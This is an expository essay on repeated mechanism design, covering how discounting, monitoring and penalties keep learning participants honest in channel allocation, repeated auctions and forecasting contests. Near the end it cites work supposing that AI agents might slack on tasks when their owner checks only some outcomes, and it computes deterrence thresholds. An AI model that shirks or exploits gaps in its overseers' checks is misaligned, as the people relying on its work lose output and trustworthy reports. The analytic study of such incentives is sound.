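# Long-term incentive compatibility in repeated mechanisms with learning participants

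## The setting: one rule, many rounds, and participants who learn

Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies how to write rules for self-interested people who know things the rule-writer does not. The field goes back to Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 described a mechanism as a communication system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. Auctions fit this description, as do procedures for allocating loans or radio channels. Much of the classic theory deals with rules that people face once, but many real rules apply repeatedly to the same participants, who remember what happened last time and adjust. A repeated rule is long-term incentive compatible if honesty and obedience give each participant the highest total payoff from now on, with payoffs from later rounds discounted.

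### Reports, recommendations and payments

In the simplest kind of mechanism, each participant reports something only it knows, such as how much it values an item. The report may be false. The designer sets and runs a rule that turns the reports into an allocation (who gets what) and a payment. A rule is usually called *strategyproof* if honest reporting is best for each participant whatever the others do. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) has about the simplest example of this format, in which the rule returns a yes or no and a price for each request, and a refused participant pays nothing. A participant's payoff is the value of what it gets minus what it pays. The payment is negative when the participant receives money.

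*Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, uses the classic example of a village deciding whether to build a bridge to show how payments can encourage honest reports. Everyone reports what the bridge is worth to them, and the village builds it if the reports add up to at least the cost. Under the rule that Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves devised in the early 1970s, each person then pays the cost minus the sum of everybody else's reports. Suppose the bridge costs 100 and the others' reports total 80. A villager who values it at 30 and reports 30 pays 20, so she gains 10. If she reports 25, she still pays 20. If she reports 10, the bridge isn't built and she loses that gain. Her report affects whether the bridge is built but not the price she pays if it is, so lying can never help her.

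A rule is incentive compatible if honest reporting gives each participant its best payoff. In Hurwicz's original, stronger sense, which the bridge rule satisfies, honesty is best regardless of what the others do. A weaker version, common in work on repeated mechanisms, requires only that honesty be best when the others are honest too.

Participants can also walk away. The outside option is what a participant gets by leaving or being shut out, and a mechanism is individually rational if taking part is worth at least that much. The mechanism is individually rational for the villager, since an honest report never commits her to paying more than the bridge is worth to her. Whether a mechanism meets this condition can depend on when participants compare the two options and what they know at the time, so anyone claiming individual rationality has to state both.

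Many mechanisms also recommend actions that participants are free not to follow. For example, a navigation service suggests a route to a driver, and a spectrum manager suggests a channel to a device. In the model from *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026), participants send reports to the designer, who privately sends each of them a recommended plan. A participant can therefore lie in its report or disobey its recommendation, and incentive compatibility has to cover both.

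A result called the revelation principle justifies considering only rules that ask for the truth. Suppose that in some mechanism, however complicated, a participant with private information *t* does best by sending the message *m(t)*. The designer can replace the mechanism with one that asks for *t* directly and sends *m(t)* on the participant's behalf. Honesty is now optimal, because the new mechanism turns a truthful report into the participant's best message, and the outcome is the same as before. Roger Myerson extended the principle to hidden actions and to mechanisms with many stages.

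### What changes when the same participants return

*Calibrated Mechanism Design* (Doval and Smolin, 2025) starts from institutions that keep one rule for a long time, such as advertising platforms with a stable auction format or lenders with a persistent scoring algorithm. Participants see their own outcomes and can draw inferences from them. In the paper's example, a seller knows whether demand is high or low, and a buyer does not. The buyer's value is either 1/2 or 1. When demand is high, a value of 1 is twice as likely as a value of 1/2; when demand is low, the odds reverse. The seller gives the good away when demand is low and charges 3/2 when it is high. A buyer with value 1 thinks high demand has probability 2/3, so she expects to pay 1. A buyer with value 1/2 thinks it has probability 1/3, so she expects to pay 1/2. Both break even on average, so neither has a reason to refuse.

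Suppose the same buyer returns and demand has not changed. She learns from one purchase which situation she is in, so she comes back for more if the good was free and never buys again if she paid 3/2. The seller's rule therefore works only on a buyer who has not yet experienced it.

Returning participants also learn about themselves and their surroundings, so their private information, which is fixed in a single round, changes over many rounds. In *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, a survey of the theory, Bergemann and Välimäki (2017) give the example of an employer who gradually finds out how productive a worker is. She learns only in the periods when she employs the worker. Her private information at any date is her current belief, so last month's report can be out of date even if it was honest. The mechanisms they study therefore require a new report from every participant in every round.

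Repeated rounds and learning give participants more occasions to lie and more knowledge to lie about. Repetition also lets the designer reward or punish participants in later rounds, which is impossible with a one-off rule. How effective this is depends on how much participants value those rounds.

### Adding up the future

The standard tool is the discount factor, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight a participant puts on a payoff one round later. If a participant expects to earn $u_t$ in the current round $t$, $u_{t+1}$ in the next and so on, the total from now on is the discounted sum

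$$V_t = u_t + \delta u_{t+1} + \delta^2 u_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{s=0}^{\infty} \delta^s u_{t+s}.$$

Everything after the first term is δ times the same kind of sum started one round later, so the formula folds up into

$$V_t = u_t + \delta V_{t+1}.$$

The continuation value $V_{t+1}$ is the discounted payoff a participant expects from round $t+1$ onwards. Its value in round $t$ is $\delta V_{t+1}$. Nearly every argument about long-term incentives involves comparing a change in $u_t$ with a change in $\delta V_{t+1}$.

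A participant who expects 0.30 in every round forever has a discounted sum of 0.30/(1 − 0.9) = 3.0 if δ = 0.9, of which 0.3 comes today and 2.7 later. If δ = 0.5, the sum is 0.6, of which 0.3 comes later. A threat to cut off all later payoffs is therefore nine times as large for a participant with δ = 0.9 as for one with δ = 0.5, although both earn the same amount per round. Economists often multiply the sum by (1 − δ) to get a per-round average, which is 0.30 in both cases.

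Ali (2011) points out in *Notes for Economics 200c*, a set of university lecture notes, that δ can represent either impatience or the probability that there will be another round. If that probability is 0.9 each time, the relationship lasts ten rounds on average. The second interpretation probably matters more for a program that bids every few seconds, since interest over a few seconds is negligible and the chance that its owner switches it off is not. Bergemann and Välimäki, like most of the literature, give all participants the same δ, so that participants can't gain merely by trading early money for late money. In practice, a designer seldom knows δ and has to guess.

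### Learning from a running average

Radio is the standard setting for participants who learn in competition with one another. Boursier and Perchet (2022) explain in *A Survey on Multi-player Bandits* that devices want to transmit on free and clear channels but cannot listen to several at once, and often no central controller directs them. Each device faces a bandit problem, in which it chooses repeatedly among options ("arms") of unknown value and sees only the result of the one it chose. Such learning has also worked outside the laboratory, in a trial in the French city of Rennes. A device chose among three channels near 868 MHz, and the server acknowledged each message that got through. After 129 transmissions, the device had twice the success rate of devices that chose at random.

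The simplest way to learn a channel's quality is to keep a running average. Li and Duan (2025), in *Competitive Multi-armed Bandit Games for Resource Sharing*, model each channel as working in any given round with some fixed, unknown probability. When several users pick the same channel, one of them, drawn at random, gets it, and the rest get nothing and see nothing of its condition. A user's estimate of the channel is

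$$\text{estimate} = \frac{\text{rounds in which the user got the channel and it worked}}{\text{rounds in which the user got the channel}}.$$

A user relies on an initial guess until its first observation, then discards the guess. A user who has had a channel ten times and found it working nine times has an estimate of 0.9. One more success moves the estimate to 10/11, or about 0.91, and one failure moves it to 9/11, or about 0.82. If 0.9 is the right probability, the expected new estimate is also 0.9, so the user has no reason to expect its estimate to drift up or down.

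The formula leaves out the rounds in which the user lost the draw, so the user must be able to identify those rounds. Li and Duan assume that users can tell when they have collided. Boursier and Perchet treat this as one of several possible cases and note that the cheapest devices often cannot detect collisions, because a failed message may mean either a bad channel or a busy one. If a device counted lost draws as failures and shared a channel worth 0.8 with two others for long enough, it would estimate the channel's value at 0.27.

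Two users of the same channel can end up with different estimates of its quality because they used it in different rounds and saw different results. One may also have won the draw more often, which makes its average steadier. If A has seen 9 successes in 10 tries, B 8 in 10 and C 4 in 5, their estimates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, but one more failure would lower B's to 0.73 and C's to 0.67. The channel's true quality may also differ between users, because signals fade with distance and frequency, as Boursier and Perchet stress. Li and Duan instead assume that each channel has the same true quality for everyone.

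Such disagreements can last a long time. Li and Duan use a standard bound on the error of an average to calculate how much data is enough to rank the channels correctly. For three users and four channels whose qualities lie at least 0.1 apart, with 90 per cent confidence that all the users have the ranking right, the bound requires each user to observe each channel about 1,100 times. That takes some 4,400 rounds even if nobody ever collides. If the users pooled their observations, about 880 per channel would be enough for the whole group, and three users on different channels could collect them in roughly 1,200 rounds. This saving is the argument for having a planner who collects reports. It applies only if each channel is equally good for every user, since otherwise A's successes are poor evidence about B's prospects.

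Li and Duan also ran a simulation with five users, eight channels and 1,000 rounds. The users began with random estimates. Their estimates of one channel, averaged over 100 repetitions, soon became close to each other and approached the true value of 0.22. Li and Duan take this as support for letting each user assume that the others share its estimates. The support is weak, because averaging over repetitions smooths away the differences between users in any single run, and those differences are what a user can lie about.

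### Three users and four channels

In a small example of Li and Duan's model, users A, B and C choose among four channels in every round. Channel 1 is worth 0.9 to A and 0.8 to both B and C. Channels 2 and 3 are worth 0.2 to everyone, and channel 4 is worth 0.05. These values are the users' own estimates, with a working channel counted as 1.

Left alone, all three users choose channel 1. Each wins the draw one time in three, so A expects 0.9/3 = 0.30 and B and C each expect 0.8/3 = 0.267. Moving to an empty channel 2 would bring only 0.2, so nobody moves. If two users were on channel 1 and the third on channel 2, the third would gain by joining them. This calculation ignores that a user might try channel 2 now and then to learn more about it. Only one of the three users gets to transmit, and channels 2 and 3 go unused.

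A planner would rather have A on channel 1, B on channel 2 and C on channel 3. By the users' own estimates, the channels would then yield 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 per round, compared with 0.833 when the users crowd together. B and C would lose by moving, so the planner charges A 0.6 for sole use of channel 1 and pays B and C 0.1 each. These amounts come from the payment formulas in Li and Duan's full mechanism, which also checks reports and punishes disobedience.

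| User | Expected payoff in the crowd | Recommended channel | Worth of that channel | Payment | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1 | 0.9 | pays 0.6 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.267 | 2 | 0.2 | receives 0.1 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.267 | 3 | 0.2 | receives 0.1 | 0.30 |

A is as well off as before, and B and C are each 0.033 better off. The planner collects 0.6, pays out 0.2 and has 0.4 left, which is most of the gain from ending the crowding.

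B expects 0.30 this round if it obeys, but 0.8/2 = 0.40 if it goes back to channel 1 and shares it with A alone. Will B obey, and will it stay round after round as it learns what it could get by leaving?

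## Honest today or honest over time: two different tests

User B does better today by disobeying the planner, but obedience may still be its best strategy over many rounds because what B does now can change what it gets later. Conversely, a participant can gain overall by lying for a while even when honesty is the best choice in every round taken alone. A designer therefore has to check immediate and long-term incentive compatibility separately.

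### The two conditions side by side

Let *h* stand for following the rule, which means reporting honestly and obeying the recommendation, and let *d* stand for any deviation. A mechanism is immediately incentive compatible if, in every round *t* and for every *d*,

$$u_t(h) \ge u_t(d).$$

It is long-term incentive compatible if

$$u_t(h) + \delta V_{t+1}(h) \ge u_t(d) + \delta V_{t+1}(d).$$

Here $V_{t+1}(h)$ is the continuation value of a participant who follows the rule now and later. $V_{t+1}(d)$ is the most a participant can expect after deviating, which may involve deviating again. *Fair Allocation in Dynamic Mechanism Design* (2024) similarly describes a buyer's best bid as the one that maximizes the buyer's utility now plus the most the buyer could achieve later. Both conditions assume that the other participants follow the rule.

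Moving the terms around gives a more useful form of the long-term condition:

$$u_t(h) - u_t(d) \ge \delta\,[V_{t+1}(d) - V_{t+1}(h)].$$

The left side is what a participant loses today by deviating, and the right side is what they gain later, discounted to today. Immediate incentive compatibility requires only that the left side is not negative. The two conditions coincide if today's behaviour has no effect on later rounds, or if δ is 0. In general, neither condition implies the other, because the right side can be positive or negative. If it is positive, a participant who lies may lose a little today but gain more later. If it is negative, a participant who gains by deviating today may lose more later.

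Papers also differ on when the long-term condition has to hold. *Nash Incentive-compatible Online Mechanism Learning via Weakly Differentially Private Online Learning* (Huh and Kandasamy, 2024) compares total payoffs over all rounds, as seen from the start. *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* (Kanoria and Nazerzadeh, 2020) defines a similar condition and a stricter one, under which honesty must be the best plan from every round onwards, whatever has happened before. The stricter condition also covers participants who have lied in the past or who reach a situation that seemed very unlikely at the start.

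### A rule that tempts participants and still holds

Suppose the planner responds to any disobedience by permanently stopping recommendations, so all three users return to channel 1. B then earns 0.267 a round instead of 0.30. If B disobeys by going back to channel 1, it gains 0.10 today but loses 0.033 in every later round. If δ = 0.9, those later losses are worth 0.9 × 0.033/0.1 = 0.30 today, three times the gain, so B obeys. If δ = 0.5, they are worth only 0.033, so B disobeys. The immediate condition fails in both cases. The calculation assumes the planner notices the disobedience and B's estimates stay the same.

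Future rounds matter even more where the designer cannot use money. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a highway with priority lanes. If the operator allocates the lanes on a single day by asking drivers how urgent their trips are, every driver will claim the greatest possible urgency. The operator can do no better than draw lots. Hylland proved in 1980 that, without money and with at least three possible outcomes, a rule can make honesty best for everyone and avoid obvious waste only by picking people at random and giving them their favourite outcome.

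When drivers use the lanes over many days, the operator can give each of them tokens that nobody can trade. Drivers bid tokens for the lanes each day, the highest bidders enter and pay, and the operator shares out the payments among all users at the end of the day. Suppose one token buys one entry, which is worth 1 on an ordinary day and 5 on an urgent one, and δ = 0.9. For a driver with one token, an ordinary trip today and an urgent trip tomorrow, spending the token today is worth 1 and saving it is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If only today mattered, the driver would have no reason to save the token, since it has no other use. Elokda and colleagues prove that in many such settings, self-interested bidding leads to the allocation that maximizes the product of the users' long-run payoffs, a standard measure that combines fairness and efficiency.

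A planner can also do this accounting without tokens. *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers* (2024) uses a method called promised utility. The planner starts with a total payoff intended for each participant. After each round's reports, it splits this total into what the participant gets now and what remains for later. A participant who reports a high value has a better chance of getting the item now, but the planner can set the remainder low enough that exaggerating brings no gain.

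### A rule that is honest in each round and rewards lying

The standard example of the opposite failure comes from online advertising, where automated auctions sell the space on web pages. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid or the seller's reserve price, whichever is higher. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed point out in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013) that many of these auctions have only one bidder. The reserve is then a price the bidder can take or leave. In a single round, the buyer does best by being honest, which means buying whenever its value is at least the price. But the same buyer may return thousands of times a day, and the seller wants to learn from its decisions.

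Amin and colleagues' simplest pricing rule starts at the highest possible price, cuts it by a fixed proportion after each refusal and keeps it the same after each sale. In a version that starts at 0.8 and cuts by a tenth, an honest buyer whose value is always 1 pays 0.8 forever and gains 0.2 per round. If the buyer refuses once, it loses 0.2 today, but the price falls to 0.72 and it saves 0.08 in every later round. With discount factor δ, those savings are worth δ × 0.08/(1 − δ) today, which is 0.08 if δ = 0.5 and 0.72 if δ = 0.9. Refusing once is better than always buying if δ is above about 0.71, and a patient buyer keeps refusing until the next price cut no longer makes up for a lost purchase.

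| δ | Refusals that maximize the buyer's total | Price from then on | Buyer's total if honest | Buyer's total with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.52 | 2.00 | 3.12 |
| 0.95 | 8 | 0.34 | 4.00 | 8.70 |
| 0.99 | 21 | 0.09 | 20.0 | 73.9 |

At δ = 0.99, the buyer gives up 21 sales and then pays about a ninth of the original price.

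A more sophisticated learning rule would not solve the seller's problem. Researchers usually judge such rules by their regret, which is how much less a rule earns in total than the best fixed choice in hindsight. A "no-regret" rule's average regret per round shrinks to zero. Amin and colleagues consider a buyer who refuses every price above a tiny amount, say 0.01. Any no-regret rule will end up offering 0.01 almost every time, because higher prices earn nothing. In hindsight, 0.01 was the best price to offer this buyer, so the seller's regret is small even though it has lost nearly all its revenue. A rule that learns faster gives the buyer this discount sooner. Amin and colleagues therefore use *strategic regret*, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer.

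Competition between bidders reduces the problem but does not remove it. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh study two bidders whose values in each round are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller sets one reserve price for both, choosing whichever would have earned the most on recent bids. If both bidders are honest, the reserve settles at 0.5, the seller earns 0.417 per round and each bidder gains 0.083. If one bidder instead bids 0.378 whenever its value is between 0.378 and 0.667, and bids honestly otherwise, the reserve falls to 0.378 and that bidder's gain rises to 0.109, more than 30 per cent higher. The seller's revenue falls to 0.383. The seller would earn 0.333 with no reserve, so one dishonest bidder removes about 40 per cent of the benefit of setting one.

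Kanoria and Nazerzadeh also explain why small lies tend to be profitable. To lower the reserve by a small amount ε, a bidder has to underbid only when its value is close to the reserve. That happens in a fraction of rounds proportional to ε, and each sale lost this way was worth only about ε to the bidder, so the total cost is proportional to ε². The saving from the lower reserve is proportional to ε, which exceeds the cost if ε is small enough. Their bidders care about long-run averages, so it doesn't matter that the cost comes first. Amin and colleagues cite evidence from real search-advertising auctions that buyers behave strategically and that this reduces sellers' revenue.

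### Why the buyer must be less patient than the seller

A seller can learn little from a perfectly patient buyer, as a short calculation shows. Suppose that the buyer's value is either always 1/2 or always 1, that there are *T* rounds, that nobody discounts, and that the seller uses a pricing rule under which honesty is the buyer's best plan over all the rounds.

Suppose a buyer with value 1/2 buys *x* times over *T* rounds, each time at 1/2 or less. The seller earns at most *x*/2, which is at least (*T* − *x*)/2 less than the *T*/2 it would have earned if it knew the value. A buyer with value 1 could imitate this buyer and gain at least *x*/2, so honesty must give it at least as much. The seller can then earn at most *T* − *x*/2 from it, which is at least *x*/2 less than the *T* it would have earned if it knew the value. The two shortfalls add up to at least *T*/2, so one of them must be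 at least *T*/4, however long the seller has had to learn.

Huh and Kandasamy prove this result for posted prices in a general form that also covers buyers who discount. Amin and colleagues had already proved a similar bound for every pricing algorithm, including those under which the buyer lies. Their bound depends on the buyer's horizon, the sum of the weights that it puts on the rounds:

$$H = 1 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots + \delta^{T-1}.$$

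For any algorithm the seller uses, there is a buyer against whom its strategic regret is at least *H*/12. If δ = 0.9, *H* is at most 10, so the bound is negligible over a long relationship. If the buyer doesn't discount, *H* equals *T*, and the seller's regret averages at least 1/12 per round however long the relationship lasts. The seller in this model counts every round equally, so it can profit from what it learns only if the buyer is less patient than it is.

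Amin and colleagues think this is realistic in advertising, because an advertiser wants to reach people soon after they have looked at its products, or before a film has left the cinemas. But a horizon of a few days covers many rounds if there are thousands of auctions a day. Their price-cutting rule has strategic regret of order *H*√*T*, so over a million rounds it is useful only if *H* is well below 1,000. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) proves that no rule in a broad family of price-cutting rules can do better than order √*T*. It then improves on this with a different algorithm, which is designed to deter the buyer from refusing prices below its value and has regret within a factor of order log *T* of the lower bound for any algorithm.

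### Learning from reports without rewarding lies

A designer who wants to learn from reports can reduce the later gain from lying or increase its immediate cost. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh describe two informal attempts to reduce the later gain in advertising. Researchers at Yahoo! dropped the highest bid from each auction when estimating bidders' values. Other sellers pool many kinds of advertising space so that no single bid matters much, but this makes the estimates for each kind less accurate.

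Kanoria and Nazerzadeh's solution gives each bidder a personal reserve price, which the seller calculates only from the other bidders' past bids. A bidder therefore can't lower its own future reserve by underbidding. It can still affect its rivals' reserves, however, so its incentive to bid honestly depends on the details of the auction.

Suppose the seller first eliminates everyone who bids below their personal reserve and then sells to the highest remaining bidder. With two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, one can bid 1 whenever its value is at least 1/2. This pushes the other's reserve up to 1 and shuts it out of every auction, which raises the overbidder's gain per round from 1/12 to 1/8. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh prevent this by selling only to the highest bidder overall, and to nobody if that bidder fails to meet its reserve. Raising a rival's reserve then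 gains a bidder nothing, because the item never passes to the next bidder.

Bidding honestly is an optimal strategy from every round onwards in this auction, even for bidders who don't discount the future. This doesn't contradict the result of Amin and colleagues, because the seller sets each bidder's price using other bidders' bids. The method therefore needs at least two bidders with similar values. If all the bidders' values follow the same distribution, from a class that includes the uniform and the normal, the seller can get within a fraction ε of the best possible revenue from a reserve price by using data from the last C·log(1/ε)/ε² rounds, where C is a constant. The loss from differences between bidders grows with the square of the difference, so small differences cause little loss.

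**Delay.** If there is only one buyer, the seller can wait before using what it learns. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study settings in which one side commits to an action, such as a price, and the other responds. Suppose the seller ignores each response for *D* rounds. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, everything the buyer could gain from round *D* onwards is worth at most δ^*D*/(1 − δ) today. A rational buyer will therefore never give up more than that amount now in order to mislead the seller. To keep it below ε, Haghtalab and colleagues set

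$$D = \left\lceil \frac{1}{1-\delta}\,\ln\frac{1}{(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon} \right\rceil .$$

For ε = 0.01, the delay is 70 rounds if δ = 0.9 and 922 rounds if δ = 0.99.

The buyer's responses are then only approximately honest, so the seller's algorithm must tolerate small errors. If the buyer's value never changes, the seller can keep a range that must contain the value and test the price in the middle. After a purchase, the seller raises the bottom of the range to slightly below the test price, and after a refusal, lowers the top to slightly above it. Each test shrinks the range by a quarter. Between tests, the seller charges a safe price below the range and ignores the responses, so the buyer has no reason to refuse. The strategic regret is of order log *T* + *H* log *H*, far below the *H*√*T* of the price-cutting rule. If the buyer's value varies from round to round, a different algorithm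 has regret of order √*T* + *H*, up to logarithmic factors. The basic versions require the seller to know δ. Haghtalab and colleagues also give versions for a seller who doesn't, which run several copies of the algorithm with different delays and have somewhat higher regret.

Huh and Kandasamy let the designer use each report immediately but limit its influence. The designer has a list of candidate rules, each of which gives participants no reason to lie in a single round. The standard learning algorithm Hedge picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(η × score), where the score is the rule's total performance on past reports. Changing one report changes any rule's probability by a factor of at most e^{4η}. This is a form of differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the result.

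A participant can still gain a little by lying, so the designer adds a penalty. With probability λ, the designer replaces the chosen rule with one meant only to make lying costly. For example, the replacement could draw a random price between 0 and 1 and sell at that price if the reported value is at least as high. A buyer who understates its value by 0.2 loses the sale whenever the price falls between the reported and true values, which happens a fifth of the time, and each lost sale would have been worth 0.1 on average. The expected cost is 0.2²/2 = 0.02, but a lie of 0.01 costs only 0.00005. Huh and Kandasamy therefore assume that participants choose their reports from a discrete list, so that every possible lie costs at least some amount β.

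Honesty is then exactly optimal over all rounds if the others are honest and λβ is at least 16ηα. The quantity α measures how far-sighted participants are and is roughly the smaller of the horizon and the number of rounds in which a participant appears. The proof starts from the last round, where lying brings only the penalty, and works backwards. Regret is of order √(α*T*), times a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules and with 1/β.

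That looks good for large *T*, but the constants are big. With α = 10, β = 0.1 and a million rounds, Huh and Kandasamy's settings make the designer run the penalty rule about half the time, and it takes a hundred million rounds to bring this down to 5 per cent. The method's main attraction is its generality, since it also works without payments, for instance when a town decides each day where to put its mobile clinics.

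*Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2025) combines delay and penalties in a problem where a planner gives one item per round to one of several participants, and each allocation uses up long-term budgets such as energy or staff time. Planners usually manage such budgets with shadow prices, which are internal charges that rise when a budget is running out and that the planner subtracts from reported values.

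Participants can manipulate shadow prices that the planner updates after every round. Suppose two participants have similar values and draw on separate budgets of equal size. If one understates its value for a while, the other gets all the items and uses up its budget quickly. The planner then raises the shadow price on that budget, which gives the participant that understated its value an advantage. Payments that make honesty best within each round don't prevent this, because the gain comes in later rounds.

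Dai and colleagues keep the shadow prices fixed within each block of rounds. In a few random rounds, about one per block, the planner instead offers the item to a random participant at a random price. As in the example above, misreporting by an amount *g* costs *g*²/2 in such a round. Participants discount the future, so a lie early in a block costs more than it can earn in the next one, and lying is tempting only near the end of a block. The loss in total value is of order √*T*, up to logarithmic factors, which is about the best a planner could do even if everyone were honest. The planner never exceeds its budgets.

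Dai and colleagues prove that a nearly honest equilibrium exists, but there could be others in which participants lie. Their simulations provide some reassurance. Programs learned by trial and error how to report, over 1,000 training runs of a 1,000-round game. They misreported under the standard method and were nearly honest under the new one.

Participants need not discount future rewards if they want the designer to learn the right thing. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) studies a contest that rewards accuracy, in which forecasters report the probability of an event in each round. The designer selects one forecaster per round and wants to do almost as well as the best of them. Each forecaster wants to be selected as often as possible over all rounds.

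The designer scores forecasts with a loss function, such as squared error, that is lowest on average for an honest report. A forecaster that believes the probability of rain is 0.7 expects a loss of 0.21 if it reports 0.7 and 0.25 if it reports 0.9. Before every selection, the designer draws new penalty points for all past rounds. For each round, it picks one forecaster at random and gives it a point with probability 1/2 plus a quarter of its loss in that round. It then selects the forecaster with the fewest points. An honest forecast minimizes the chance of a point in each round, and so maximizes the chance of selection in every later round.

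Giving points to several forecasters for the same event would produce more information, but honesty would no longer be exactly optimal. Giving points to only one forecaster per event increases regret substantially when there are many forecasters. With *N* forecasters, regret is of order √(*TN*) log *T*, compared with √(*T* log *N*) if everyone were honest regardless of incentives. If the designer sees only the selected forecaster's report, regret rises to order *T*^{2/3}*N*^{1/3} log *T*. The proof also assumes that each forecaster believes the rounds are independent, so that it learns nothing about the next day's event from one day's outcome or the others' forecasts that day.

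### What the participants already know

In all of these models, participants know their own values before they act, so only the designer has anything to learn about those values. Amin and colleagues' buyer knows its value in each round and the distribution that the values come from, and Haghtalab and colleagues also assume that the buyer knows the seller's algorithm. Huh and Kandasamy's participants know all their own values in advance. Bidders in Kanoria and Nazerzadeh's auctions and participants in Dai and colleagues' allocation problem see their value for the current item before they report it. Komiyama and colleagues fix every forecaster's beliefs before the contest starts.

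*An Optimal Dynamic Mechanism for Multi-Armed Bandit Processes* (2010) covers a different kind of participant, whose private value changes each time it receives the item, much as Bergemann and Välimäki's employer learns about a worker only by employing her. The mechanism must make honesty the best response at each date, given what the participant has experienced so far, and must always make taking part worth at least as much as leaving. Users A, B and C are participants of this kind. B's estimate of 0.8 for channel 1 comes from ten tries, and one more try would change both what B gains by disobeying today and what it expects to lose later.

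## Working out whether a future loss outweighs a gain today

User B earns 0.30 a round by obeying the planner and could earn 0.40 today by joining A on channel 1. B's estimates will change with experience, but suppose for now that they stay the same. Suppose also that the planner cannot fine B and can only threaten to shut it out from the next round onwards. B would then have only its outside option, perhaps a slower network elsewhere.

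### The deterrence condition

Let *g* be what a participant gains today by breaking the rule, *L* what it loses in each later round if the designer notices, and *q* the probability that the designer notices. Losing *L* in every later round is worth

$$\delta L + \delta^2 L + \delta^3 L + \dots = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,L$$

today, and the participant suffers this loss only with probability *q*. It therefore has no reason to break the rule if

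$$g \le q\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,L, \qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad \delta \ge \frac{g}{g+qL}.$$

This is the long-term condition from the previous section for the case where the designer notices a breach at once or never, the penalty starts in the next round, and the loss per round stays the same forever. The factor δ/(1 − δ) converts the loss per round into a discounted total. It is 1 when δ = 0.5, 3 when δ = 0.75 and 9 when δ = 0.9.

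B gains 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 by disobeying. In each later round, it loses the difference between 0.30 and its payoff once the planner has punished it.

| What B gets per round after punishment | Chance that the planner notices | Loss per later round | Smallest δ that deters B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (outside option) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 (better outside option) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| 0.267 (all three users back on channel 1) | 1 | 0.033 | 0.75 |
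| 0.20 (outside option) | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

If the planner misses half of all breaches, B might plan to disobey until the planner notices. This doesn't change the threshold. Suppose the outside option is 0.20 and δ = 2/3. A B that disobeys until the planner shuts it out expects a total *W* that satisfies

$$W = 0.40 + \tfrac{2}{3}\left(\tfrac12 \times 0.60 + \tfrac12 W\right),$$

where 0.60 is the value of receiving 0.20 forever. The solution is *W* = 0.90, exactly what B would earn by obeying forever.

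A planner who monitors more closely can deter less patient participants. With an outside option of 0.20, a planner who notices every breach can deter a B with δ = 0.5, but one who notices a tenth of breaches can deter B only if B's δ is at least 0.91.

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, applies the same reasoning to AI agents that keep an account, a memory and a continuing stream of tasks. The owner pays a bonus for each verified success and withdraws the bonus forever after a verified failure. Su's threshold for δ is the formula above with *q* = 1 and an outside option of zero. Su argues that an agent's δ depends on how its owner runs it, particularly on whether its memory and track record carry over between tasks. Resetting the agent sets δ to zero, so the threat of later losses has no effect.

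Su's formula is too optimistic, because it assumes that the owner catches every agent that slacks and never punishes one that works hard. Suppose the bonus is 1, hard work costs the agent 0.3 and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, slacking costs nothing and succeeds half the time, and the owner checks half of all outcomes. Su's formula gives a threshold of 0.4. If the owner punishes only the failures it verifies, the threshold is 0.8, because a slacking agent often escapes and a hard-working one sometimes loses its bonus by bad luck.

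If the planner collects a fine of more than 0.10 in the same round as the breach, B is left with less than 0.30 today, so it obeys whatever its δ. If the planner notices only half of all breaches, the fine has to exceed 0.20. The planner must be able to take the money before B can leave, for example from a deposit.

A fine due in the next round gives the planner no more power than permanent exclusion, because B can leave instead of paying. With an outside option of 0.20, staying is worth 0.10 more per round than leaving, or 0.10/(1 − δ) in total, so B will not pay a larger fine than that. Discounted to the round in which B disobeys, the largest fine B would pay is worth 0.10 × δ/(1 − δ), which equals the loss from permanent exclusion.

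### Checking one deviation at a time

The inequality compares obeying forever with disobeying once, but B could also disobey in every third round, or behave well for a year and then cheat for a week. A reviewer can ignore these other plans when the conditions for the one-shot deviation principle are met. Under that principle, if breaking a rule once and following it ever after brings no gain at any point, then following the rule is the participant's best plan from every point onwards.

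The argument starts by supposing that some complicated plan beats following the rule. Since the participant discounts the future, rounds far enough ahead hardly matter, so using the plan for long enough and then returning to the rule must also beat the rule. From the last round in which this shortened plan breaks the rule, it consists of a single breach followed by obedience. By assumption, this brings no gain, so the participant can drop that breach and do at least as well. Repeating the step removes every breach and leaves the rule itself, so the shortened plan cannot have beaten the rule.

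The phrase "at every point" is essential because it includes situations that arise only after the participant has broken the rule. B faces few of these. It is either in good standing, where it must weigh 0.10 today against the later loss, or shut out, where it has nothing to decide. If the threat is a return to crowding, the reviewer also has to check that B would stay in the crowd. It would, because an empty channel is worth less to B.

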